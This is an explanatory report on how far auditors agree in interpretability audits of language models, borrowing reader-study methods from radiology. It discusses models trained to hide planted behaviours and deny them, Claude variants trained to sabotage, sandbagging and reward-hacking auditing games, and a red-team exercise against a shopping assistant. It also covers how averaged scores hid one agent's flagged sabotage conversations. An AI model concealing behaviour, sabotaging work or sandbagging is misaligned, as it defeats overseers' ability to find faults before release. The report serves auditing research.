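# Multi-reader studies and agreement between auditors in interpretability audits

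## Why the auditor is part of the test

An interpretability audit examines an AI model with tools that show what happens inside it. The models are mostly large language models, which turn text into long lists of numbers, pass those numbers through dozens of layers of computation and produce a reply piece by piece. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. Researchers audit a model to check for hidden or unintended behaviours that ordinary use might never bring out, such as a slant towards one country's interests or a habit of sabotaging certain work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, audits new models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether a light version of that process would catch a bad model.

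An auditor is the person, team or AI agent that interprets the output of interpretability tools and often decides what to examine next. An AI auditor is a language model working with a given prompt, tools and budget. Two auditors can examine the same model with the same tools and reach different conclusions. A report that an audit found nothing is therefore hard to use without some idea of how often another auditor would have found something.

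In this report, a case is the thing under judgement, usually a whole model. A read is one auditor's examination of one case. It ends in a verdict, which can be a yes or no, a probability, or a written hypothesis about the model's behaviour. The tool condition is the set of tools the auditor may use in that read.

### One read from start to finish

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing audit methods. Each is a planted-behaviour model, meaning the researchers trained a hidden behaviour into it and can check any verdict against the truth. One of the behaviours is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific legislation. To plant it in one of the models, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 invented documents describing this behaviour in a fictional model. They then trained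 it not to admit the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target, and in one tool condition it could also call up the output of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with short text labels. The researchers had fixed the inputs to be 50 standard prompts, one layer of the model, and the 50 strongest features at each position in the text, minus those a filter removed as noise. For this target, the list included features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. The auditor hypothesised from these that something was odd about the target's views on AI policy, and it asked about policy until the replies showed a selective bias against regulating AI. At the end of each read, the auditor listed ten candidate behaviours, and another language model checked whether any matched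 the planted one.

The auditor named the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the feature list and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. The improvement is large, but the authors picked this case as an illustration, and sparse autoencoders helped little across the whole benchmark. The tool takes no settings, so every run could call up the same list about the same model, and the auditor had the same prompt and budget each time. Even so, half the runs failed to name the behaviour. Such differences between repeated reads by one auditor are within-auditor variation, while differences between auditors on the same case are between-auditor variation.

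Four tools that look inside a model come up again and again in such audits:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once and many have a meaning people can name.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, for instance one that separates honest from dishonest answers, and the auditor compares the steered reply with the normal one.
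- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, which gives the words the model would produce if the computation stopped there.

Each of these outputs can be read in more than one way. Under honesty steering, for example, the AuditBench models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the auditor followed false leads.

### Radiologists and the same films

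Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A mammogram shows patches of light and dark, and a radiologist has to decide whether one of them may be a tumour. The correspondence with an audit is close enough to borrow methods from:

| Radiology | Interpretability audit |
|---|---|
| Patient | Model |
| Imaging method | Tool condition |
| Scan | Tool output |
| Radiologist | Auditor |
| Radiologist's report | Verdict |
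| Biopsy or later follow-up | Planted behaviour, where there is one |

In the classic measurement, from 1994, Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms without knowing the diagnoses. Of these, 27 were from women with confirmed breast cancer and 123 were from women with no sign of it after three years of follow-up. *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), a Yale thesis on the same experiment, describes the precautions: original films instead of copies, one standard form, and no time limit.

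The ten radiologists recommended an immediate work-up (more views, an ultrasound or a biopsy) for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer. These percentages are their sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that a reader flags. They also recommended a work-up for 11% to 65% of the women without cancer, so their specificity, the share of cases without the condition that a reader clears, ranged from 35% to 89%. For a quarter of the women, one radiologist advised routine follow-up and another advised a biopsy. Median agreement between pairs of radiologists was 78%, but that figure counts near misses as partial agreement. In the pair that Howard works through, the two radiologists gave exactly the same diagnosis for only 71 of the 150 women. Kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, which is usually called moderate.

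Part of this spread comes from differences in caution. Radiologists with high sensitivity often also sent many healthy women for work-up, and two people can see the same shadow and differ only in how much suspicion they need before acting. Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a flag, for the same reason. When Howard counted only the films that radiologists had labelled suspicious for cancer, sensitivity fell to between 37% and 85%.

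The area under the ROC curve is meant to keep readers' caution from affecting the comparison. It is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs usable scores, which can be hard to get. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014), ten radiologists looked for polyps in bowel scans of 107 patients. This was a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers judge several cases so that the result can generalize to other readers and cases. The radiologists scored only what they took to be polyps, the statisticians filled the gaps with zeros, and each reader used the rest of the scale differently. For one reader, three standard methods of computing the area gave 0.47, 0.59 and 0.64. An audit will have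 the same problem if it asks for a probability and the auditor leaves it blank whenever they find nothing.

Readers differ in what they see as well as in how cautious they are. When Howard's radiologists met to review their disagreements, they found that much of the disagreement arose because they had not seen the same things on the film. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (2026) provides similar evidence from more than 400,000 women whose films two readers judged independently. Agreement was lower when one or both readers recalled many women for further tests, apparently because such readers recall different additional women. If readers differed only in caution, the one who recalled more women would recall everyone the other did.

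The ten radiologists in the 1994 study were not a random sample; the researchers knew nine of them through professional contacts. Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, addressed this by drawing 50 accredited centres at random from across the United States. The 108 radiologists who took part read the same set of films, and their sensitivity still varied by at least 40%. The ten radiologists in the 1994 study also read their films again after five months and did not fully reproduce their first answers, although they were more consistent with themselves than with one another.

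Pathologists, whose reading of a biopsy usually settles whether a mammogram was right, also disagree. When 115 of them in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, they matched an expert panel's diagnosis 75% of the time. The figure was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. The panel's three experts had initially agreed on only 180 of the study's 240 biopsies. Disagreement is most common in borderline cases, and a reference standard based on human judgement includes some of it.

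### An auditor chooses what to look at

Auditing differs most from radiology in that the auditor chooses what to do next. Radiologists in a reader study usually get a fixed image, so any disagreement between them comes from how they read it. Two auditors who start from the same feature list may give the model different prompts and get different responses, and after that they are judging different evidence.

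Sheshadri and colleagues give examples of auditors diverging both in the evidence they gather and in how they interpret it. In one tool condition, the auditor could have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which can bring out things the model withholds in conversation, but in two thirds of those runs it never tried. In another, the auditor could read summaries of earlier test conversations with the model. In runs where it did, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. Auditors also misread evidence they had. One model was trained to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. The summaries described this rising enthusiasm, but auditors attributed it to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

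A blind test by Treutlein and colleagues comes closer to a reader study. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, added two benign versions, and had an AI agent generate about 2,100 test conversations. The agent scored each conversation and wrote a summary for each model. Only one saboteur stood out from the summaries and average scores alone. A human researcher read the highest-scoring of these conversations and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. The agent had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but they were obscured when it aggregated its results over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

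This was a behavioural audit without interpretability tools, with one human and five models. The human relied on the agent's scores to decide what to read, so the study compares an agent alone with an agent plus a person. Still, it is good evidence that the auditor matters even when everyone gets the same material. A study can fix the evidence in this way to isolate how auditors read it, but this leaves out much of what an auditor does.

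Unlike a radiologist in a screening study, who knows what the question is, an auditor also often has to come up with it. On a model trained to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the sparse autoencoder listed directly relevant features about the format of competitive programming problems, but auditors asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The verdicts in such an audit are free-form sentences, so someone has to decide whether two of them mean the same thing before anyone can count agreement.

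### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement, or how closely verdicts on the same case match each other, can be high even when accuracy, or how closely they match the truth, is low. The two are especially easy to confuse when the truth is unavailable. With the peppy model, for example, two auditors could read the summaries and both wrongly write down "sycophancy".

The same can happen across a set of models. For example, two auditors might give yes-or-no answers on 20 models, 10 of which have a planted behaviour. Both flag the same 3 planted models and miss the same 6, and only auditor A catches the tenth. Both clear the same 9 clean models, and only auditor B raises a false alarm on the last. They agree on 18 of the 20 models (90%), yet A's sensitivity is 40% and B's is 30%.

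For yes-or-no verdicts the relation is exact. Write *d* for the share of cases on which the two auditors differ and *b* for the share on which both are wrong. Then

error rate of A + error rate of B = *d* + 2*b*.

In the example this is 30% + 40% = 10% + 2 × 30%. The two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, since one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. But low disagreement doesn't guarantee few errors, because *b* can be large while *d* is small. Auditors can easily share mistakes, since they often work from the same misleading output, and two AI auditors may be copies of one model.

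No one knows the right answer for an ordinary model awaiting release, so only *d* can be observed. Estimating *b* requires both models with planted behaviours and clean models. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor gets ten guesses at each, so the success rates are a generous measure of sensitivity and don't measure specificity. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models, and the human auditor put the probability of sabotage below 50% for both, compared with more than 97% for the sabotaging models. Even with a proper mix of models, such tests may overstate the auditor's accuracy because, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, a behaviour added by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely.

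## What past audits show about differences between auditors

Few audits have had several auditors examine the same case, which is necessary for measuring how auditors differ. Most used one auditor, and some of those that used many had them all examine a single model.

Suppose auditor *i* has probability *p*ᵢⱼ of reaching the right verdict on case *j* under a given tool condition. Between-auditor variation means that *p*ᵢⱼ differs between auditors, and within-auditor variation means that it is strictly between 0 and 1. If two auditors each read a case once and only one reaches the right verdict, the reason could be skill or luck, and each auditor would need to read the case repeatedly to distinguish the two.

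### Human teams

In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal the objective, and the teams did not know what they were looking for. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it.

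This game is the closest to a radiology reader study among the whole-model audits with human auditors, but it consists of only four reads of one case. Even if the teams were a random sample of comparable teams, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such teams that would succeed runs from 19% to 99%. It is also impossible to tell from the result whether the teams differed in skill, in luck, or in the tools and data they could use.

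Repeating the game with the same teams would show how much of the difference between them was luck, but a team that has learned the hidden objective can't search for it again. The radiologists in the 1994 mammogram experiment could reread their films after five months because 150 films are much harder to remember than a single hidden objective.

The UK AI Security Institute's game on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it is able to do, had more cases but fewer auditors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that with only ten models and one team of auditors, they could not estimate detection rates quantitatively. More models would have improved the estimate for that team, but would not have shown how another team would have done. The saboteur audit by Treutlein and colleagues has the same limit, since one person and an AI agent judged five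 models.

### AuditBench: one auditor and thousands of reads

An AI auditor can start each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat a read as often as their budget allows. AuditBench does this on a large scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models for it, four for each of 14 behaviours. They planted the behaviour with either invented documents about it or example conversations that displayed it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalized confessions.

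Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times under each of 13 tool conditions, a total of 11,648 reads. In each run it wrote 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before settling on its ten guesses. The main success rates, averaged over all 56 models, were:

| Tool condition | Runs that named the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
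| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor sets the opening words of the model's reply. None of these tools gives access to the model's internals. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the target model answers them all, and the auditor gets the whole batch.

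Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone.

Success rates varied widely with the model being audited. Averaged over all tool conditions, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stricter method. On the latter group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. A study that gave the easy models to one auditor and the hard ones to another would find a large difference in success rates even if the auditors were identical.

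#### What the tools surface and what the auditor concludes

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output outside a full investigation. In one test, Haiku 4.5 saw the output in a single prompt and guessed ten behaviours from that alone. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model that knew the planted behaviour, judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the auditor in practice, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

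Haiku 4.5 made the guesses in both the single-prompt test and the full investigations, so the gap can't come from using a weaker model to interpret the evidence. The comparison is inexact because the separate tests of some tools used different inputs, but much of the gap seems to come from how the auditor used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditor often called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the audited model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some of the behaviours planted with documents, but the auditor found these in only about 15% of runs with the plain version of the tool.

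Another auditor might therefore do much better with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. The success rates above come from audits by Haiku 4.5, and the tools could rank differently with another auditor.

The Petri condition shows how background material can change an auditor's results. Petri holds test conversations with a model based on written scenarios. Before the audits, the researchers ran its 106 default scenarios on every model and kept the 50 conversations per model that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The auditor could read summaries or full transcripts of these conversations.

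With Petri, the auditor's overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, though it rose for some behaviours. Some models had learned to defer to users who were wrong. The auditor identified this in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri. Other models withheld information when users might harm animals, and for these the count fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Petri's default scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. In half of the runs where the auditor read Petri's summaries, it used its own questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. Two auditors with different background material could disagree in the same way, each doing better on different models.

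#### What sixteen runs measure

All the differences so far are between tools or between models. For each model and tool condition, the 16 runs estimate *p*ᵢⱼ for one auditor, so they measure only within-auditor variation.

High consistency between repeated reads does not show that an auditor is good. In the earlier results for the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the feature list and 1 of 16 with chat alone. Two runs picked at random from the 16 have the same outcome, success or failure, 47% of the time with the feature list and 88% of the time with chat alone. The auditor was more consistent with chat alone because it nearly always failed.

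The success rate in each case is also uncertain, since eight successes in sixteen runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Some of the variation may come from the target, whose replies can differ between runs, or from the language model that grades the guesses, rather than from the auditor. More runs would give a more precise figure for Haiku 4.5, but a different auditor might find the behaviour every time or never.

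The benchmark's overall average also hides within-auditor variation. A success rate of 35.5% could mean that the auditor always succeeds on about a third of the models and always fails on the rest, in which case repeating a read would be pointless. It could also mean that the auditor succeeds about a third of the time on every model, in which case four independent reads would find the behaviour at least once about 83% of the time. The actual results are somewhere in between. With chat alone, the auditor reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which show up in ordinary replies, but rarely found a tendency to praise only the work of Anthropic researchers.

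The large number of reads also exposed a fault in the cases. An automated scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found that, in about a fifth of them, a model with the stricter training finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. An error in the training data caused this, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

Before the correction, an auditor who reported this oddity would have been marked wrong despite describing the model correctly, because the scoring rule counts only the planted behaviour. Quirks already present in the original Llama model can cause the same problem. Two auditors who name different behaviours may therefore both have found real behaviours of the model.

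### A second AI auditor

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a behavioural study of how the context given to an auditor affects what the auditor brings out, adds a second AI auditor. Its auditors are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chosen as an example of a highly capable model, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, chosen for its weaker guardrails. Grok 4.5 is also a target, along with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model.

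The auditor and the target can each change the direction of a conversation, so the analysis treats each pair as a separate group. For each of three behaviours, a regression estimates how much each kind of added context changes each group's scores, compared with no added context.

This design lets us compare the two auditors on the same target, which isn't possible with AuditBench. But two auditors chosen for their differences can't show how much AI auditors vary in general. The comparison also can't show whether a difference between them comes from ability, guardrails or something else.

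### Seventy-one people and one shopping assistant

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) involved many more human auditors. In February 2026, 71 students on one university course tried to make a shopping assistant fail, for example by getting it to recommend something dangerous or invent a product's specifications. Most had no experience of such testing. The audit was behavioural and used no interpretability tools.

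Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first. Three AI agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate per student was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successful attack in either condition.

These look like wide differences between people, but each person made very few attempts. The students sent 248 attacks without help and 310 with it, or about 3.5 and 4.4 each, so a student with one success in four attempts already has a rate of 25%. A rough calculation shows how much of the spread could be chance. Suppose that all students were equally good and that every attack succeeded at the overall rate for its condition, which was 4.4% without help and 16.5% with it. A student who made the average number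 of attempts would then have a probability of

(1 − 0.044)^3.5 × (1 − 0.165)^4.4 ≈ 0.39

of never succeeding. That predicts about 28 students with no success, compared with the actual 35. The excess hints at real differences between students, but luck and unequal numbers of attempts could explain it. The study is good evidence that AI help raised the success rate on average, and weak evidence about which students were better auditors.

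Students also differed in what they tried. A typical attack strategy was tried by 10 of the 71 students without help and about 21 with help. Without help, three or fewer students tried each of the four rarest strategies. Students could choose their own products and attacks, so one who found nothing may have judged the replies well but asked the wrong questions.

For the same reason, the study can't measure agreement between students. Each judged the replies to their own attacks, and no two had to judge the same conversation. The study does measure how often students agreed with the AI agent. The agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges. The student recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275, and the same severity in 222. Students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

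Some students said that the agent caught problems they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless conversations. Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity with help, compared with 14% without it. The attacks also differed, so Park and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to the agent that flagged failures. If two auditors both tend to accept the same assistant's suggestions, they will agree more often whether or not the assistant is right.

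### Ratings of single features

Judging a single feature of a sparse autoencoder takes much less work than auditing a whole model, so it should be easier to get several people to judge the same feature. Early studies generally covered more features instead.

In 2024, for example, researchers tested a new design called the gated sparse autoencoder by having people judge whether its features were interpretable, answering yes, maybe or no. For one language model, five people each rated one feature of the new design and one of the standard design at each of 15 places in the model. That makes 150 ratings for 150 features, so each feature apparently got a single rating. For another model, seven people rated 192 features, and each feature again apparently got one rating.

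This was a sensible way to compare the designs because each person rated both at the same place in the model, without knowing which was which, so a strict rater would be strict with both. On a scale from 0 for no to 2 for yes, the gated design averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Since the researchers drew the features at random, the raters' average scores could also suggest that one person was more lenient than another. But no feature had two ratings, so no one can compute how often two people would agree on the same feature.

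*Jumping Ahead* (2024) used a similar approach to compare three autoencoder designs. Five people each rated a feature from every autoencoder, in random order, and the designs scored about equally on interpretability. This study was also meant to compare autoencoders rather than raters.

When two people rate a feature together, their rating counts as one read by one auditor, so it can't show how much auditors differ. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors jointly inspected 30 random features from each autoencoder. They acknowledged that the method relied on subjective judgement and expected errors in both directions, such as finding a single meaning in a feature that has several, or missing an abstract pattern. Separate ratings would have given some idea of how much these judgements depended on the person.

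#### Three people and an AI judge

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini could stand in for human judges. Three people each worked through 30 features. For each feature, they read texts that activated it, summarized the pattern in a sentence, and predicted which of 15 new texts would also activate it, making 450 predictions per person. The study compares each person with GPT-5-mini instead of with the other two people. Their predictions matched the model's 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time.

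These figures still set a minimum for how often the people agreed with one another, assuming that all three judged the same texts. The predictions are yes or no, so two people disagree only where exactly one of them differs from the AI. The two people who matched the AI on 97.8% and 96.7% of the texts therefore agreed with each other on at least 100% − 2.2% − 3.3% = 94.5% of them.

The results are less reassuring for scores of whole features. The correlation between a person's scores and the AI's was between 0.63 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is probably because most predictions were correct for most features, so the scores would be close together and a few mismatches could change which feature looked more interpretable. Auditors who agree on most individual texts may therefore still rank features differently.

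#### Two people and the same forty features

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two people directly. An AI agent had written a three-part explanation of each feature: the text that activates it, what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is strengthened, and how the two are connected. One feature responds to text about tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu more likely.

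Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders rated the explanations of the same 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the system's own scores. They rated, from 1 to 5, how plausible the connection between each feature's input and output was. They also labeled the connection "equivalent" if the input and output were the same concept, "shift" if they were different concepts with a clear link, or "break" if they had no established link.

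| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, from 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (weighted) |
| Plausibility of at least 4, yes or no | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Relation between input and output, three labels | 70.0% | 0.576 |

Weighted kappa gives less weight to a one-point disagreement than to a larger one, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures. But on a yes-or-no measure of plausibility, the researchers still agreed on 37 of 40 features, compared with 28 of 40 for the labels. The people and the features were the same, so the difference must come from the question. Deciding whether two concepts are the same or merely linked apparently leaves more room for interpretation than deciding whether an explanation is plausible.

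The high figures for plausibility probably overstate how well two auditors would agree in a real audit. The researchers judged finished explanations, whereas auditors usually have to come up with their own and decide what evidence to collect. Liu and colleagues also chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, and people agree more easily on a mixture of clearly good and clearly bad explanations than on a set of middling ones.

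The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement on labels runs from about 55% to 82%. That interval accounts for variation in the choice of features but not in the choice of researchers. Another pair of researchers might agree much more or much less, and results from one pair can't show how much agreement varies between pairs. The ten radiologists in the 1994 experiment formed 45 pairs, so that variation could be measured.

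### What each study can estimate

*Audit tools of the trade* comes closest to the ideal of several auditors reading several whole models repeatedly, but it has only two auditors and two models, and it uses no interpretability tools. Existing interpretability audits of whole models have either several teams on one model or one auditor on many models. So no one has a good estimate of how much auditors differ when they use interpretability tools on the same models.

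| Study | Auditors | Cases | Reads per case | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-team game (2025) | 4 human teams | 1 model | 4, one per team | Very rough success rate on this model |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1 human team | 10 models | All by the same team | Results for this team only, with no reliable detection rate |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 1 AI auditor | 56 models | 16 per tool condition | Within-auditor variation, and differences between tools and models for this auditor |
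| *Audit tools of the trade* | 2 AI auditors | 2 models | Conversations by different auditors | Differences between these two auditors |
| Park and colleagues | 71 students | 1 shopping assistant | 71 sessions per tool condition | Average effect of AI help, with weak evidence on differences between students |
| Gated autoencoder ratings (2024) | 5 and 7 people | 150 and 192 features | 1 | Difference between autoencoder designs, but not agreement |
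| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | 2 people working together | 30 features per autoencoder | 1 joint read | Share of features this pair found interpretable, but not agreement |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 people | 30 features | 3 | Each person's agreement with an AI judge, and a lower limit on agreement between people |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 researchers | 40 features | 2 | Agreement for this pair on each question |

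## Designing a study with several auditors

Researchers who want to measure how much auditors differ have to decide what evidence the auditors get, what each auditor writes down at the end, and who audits which model. These decisions limit which comparisons the researchers can make later.

### Fixed packets and free investigations

Researchers can give every auditor the same packet of tool outputs, such as a feature list and 50 replies from the model. Any disagreement then comes from how the auditors interpret the evidence or from chance. Researchers can instead let each auditor investigate freely, which is closer to a real audit, but the auditors will then also be working from different evidence.

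Reader studies of medical software usually resemble the packet. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a review of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates such software, describes many of them as controlled "laboratory" studies. Readers see the images, with or without the software's output, but not the patient history they would have in a clinic. This makes the software's effect easier to isolate but gives a less realistic picture of how well clinicians perform.

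The person who builds a packet can easily leak the answer into it. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the filter on their sparse autoencoder using 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew. A weak filter let through too much noise, and a strong one discarded too much. Packets need similar tuning, but researchers should do it on models that the auditors won't read, then apply the same rule to every model. The packet should also use the same inputs as the tool in the free investigation. AuditBench's separate test of the sparse autoencoder instead used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", rather than the auditor's 50.

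In an intermediate design, all auditors answer the same question but can differ in where they look. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor a transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, the auditor could first make up to five calls to an interpretability tool, choosing which parts of the transcript to examine. The tools changed some answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out, so none of the three tools improved the predictions.

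#### Using both on the same models

A study can get both kinds of read from the same auditor if the packet comes first. The auditor reads the packet and records a verdict that they can't change. They then investigate freely and record a second verdict. Suppose two auditors do this for 40 models, answering yes or no each time:

| | Agree after investigating | Disagree after investigating |
|---|---|---|
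| **Agreed on the packet** | 27 models | 7 models |
| **Disagreed on the packet** | 4 models | 2 models |

The auditors disagreed on 6 models after reading the packets and on 9 after investigating freely. The investigation resolved four of the original disagreements and created seven new ones, so the net increase of three understates its effect. Differences in evidence can't explain the first six disagreements, since the auditors had the same packets. The seven new ones could come from different evidence or from different interpretations of similar evidence.

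Exchanging logs can separate these two explanations. The researchers take auditor A's log, which records A's actions and what the tools and the model returned, remove A's notes and verdict, and give it to auditors C and D. They give B's log of the same model to E and F. None of these four has seen the model before. If two readers of the same log disagree on 15% of models, and two readers of different logs disagree on 25%, then the difference in evidence added ten percentage points to the disagreement rate.

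This comparison needs many models, because four verdicts on one model could differ by chance. It also understates the role of interpretation, because Auditor A chose each question based on how A interpreted earlier answers, and those choices shaped the log. Starting everyone with the same packet has a similar drawback, because it probably makes the later investigations more alike than they would be in practice.

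### The form of the verdict

A yes-or-no verdict is the easiest to analyse, but it mixes what an auditor saw with how cautious the auditor is. A probability keeps more information, if auditors use the scale properly. This choice can change which readers a tool appears to help, as in the bowel-scan study by Mallett and colleagues. Software that pointed out possible polyps raised three radiologists' sensitivity by 21, 22 and 13 percentage points, with smaller losses of specificity, but lowered their area under the ROC curve. Another radiologist had no gain in sensitivity but one of the largest gains in area.

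The fitted curves depended heavily on a few false alarms. One radiologist had only two, with confidence scores of 40 and 50. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the area under the curve rose from 0.84 to 0.96, so more confident mistakes made the radiologist look better. They concluded that sensitivity and specificity were more reliable for their data.

Part of the problem was that a normal bowel has many irregularities, and radiologists could not practically score them all. An auditor judging a whole model gives only one score, so researchers can require a probability for every model, including those where the auditor found nothing. They should also decide in advance which scores count as positive. *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography* had readers rate the probability of cancer on a seven-point scale and counted a score of 4 or more as positive. The same scores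 can then be used to calculate both the area under the curve and the sensitivity. In an audit, the cut-off could be the point at which the auditor would advise against releasing the model.

Neither form works well when the auditor has to discover what is wrong. A ranked list of hypotheses suits that task better. With ten hypotheses, researchers can report how often the first was right, how often one of the first three was, and how often any was. Auditors given ten slots tend to fill them even for a clean model, so each hypothesis also needs a probability, and "nothing found" has to be an acceptable answer.

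#### Grading free text

When auditors write hypotheses in their own words, a grader has to decide whether a hypothesis matches the planted behaviour, or whether two auditors' hypotheses match each other. The grader can be a person or a language model, as in AuditBench, and it makes mistakes of its own. Let *p* be the share of verdicts that really name the behaviour, *a* the share of correct verdicts that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of incorrect verdicts that it accepts. The success rate that the study reports is then

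*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose that auditors truly succeed 30% of the time with chat alone and 50% with an added tool. If the grader accepts 90% of successes (*a*) and 10% of failures (*f*), the study would report 34% and 50%, so the tool's measured benefit would be 16 points instead of 20. An *f* of 10% is plausible when auditors submit long lists of hypotheses. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect hypotheses will pass about 10% of lists of ten incorrect hypotheses, if its errors are independent.

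Worse, the grader may judge verdicts differently depending on which tools the auditor had. Auditors who have seen a feature list may borrow its vocabulary, and a grader may find that wording more or less convincing. Graders should therefore not know which auditor or tool condition a verdict came from. It also helps if all verdicts follow a standard format, such as one sentence on what the model does and one on when it does it.

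To check a grader, researchers need people to grade a sample of the same verdicts. *Performance of an automated registration-based method for longitudinal lesion matching* describes a good procedure from medicine, where the task was to match tumours in one scan to the same tumours in a later scan. Two physicians matched them independently, then met to agree on a single answer for each, and the researchers judged the matching software against that consensus. The independent stage shows how hard the task is for people, which researchers need to know to interpret the software's score.

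In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people recruited online made 400 judgements, scoring model replies against written descriptions of objectives. The correlation between their scores and a language model's was 0.497. A figure like this could mean that the language model is a poor judge, that the people are inconsistent, or both. Measuring agreement between people who scored the same replies would help distinguish these explanations.

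Some checks on the grader need no extra work from auditors. Researchers can have it grade the verdicts on one model against the behaviour planted in a different one. Nearly every match is then an error, so the match rate estimates *f*. They can also give the grader paraphrases of the true behaviour, and the share it accepts estimates *a*. They can test it on near misses too, such as "sycophancy" for the model that becomes too peppy. Grading everything twice shows whether the grader is consistent.

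Matching auditors' hypotheses to one another is harder than matching them to a known answer. A grader might accept that "flatters users" matches "tells users what they want to hear", and that this matches "gives in when users are wrong", but reject a match between the first and the last. The measured agreement then depends on which pairs the grader compares. One solution is to sort all the hypotheses into a fixed set of categories before comparing them, and to have two people independently sort at least a sample.

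#### The reason as well as the verdict

Two auditors can both flag a model for different reasons. Mallett and colleagues counted a patient with polyps as detected even if the radiologist had marked something that was not a polyp. This suited their purpose because any positive scan leads to an examination of the whole bowel, which would find any real polyps. A flagged AI model has no equally thorough follow-up, so developers who look for the wrong fault may leave the real one in place.

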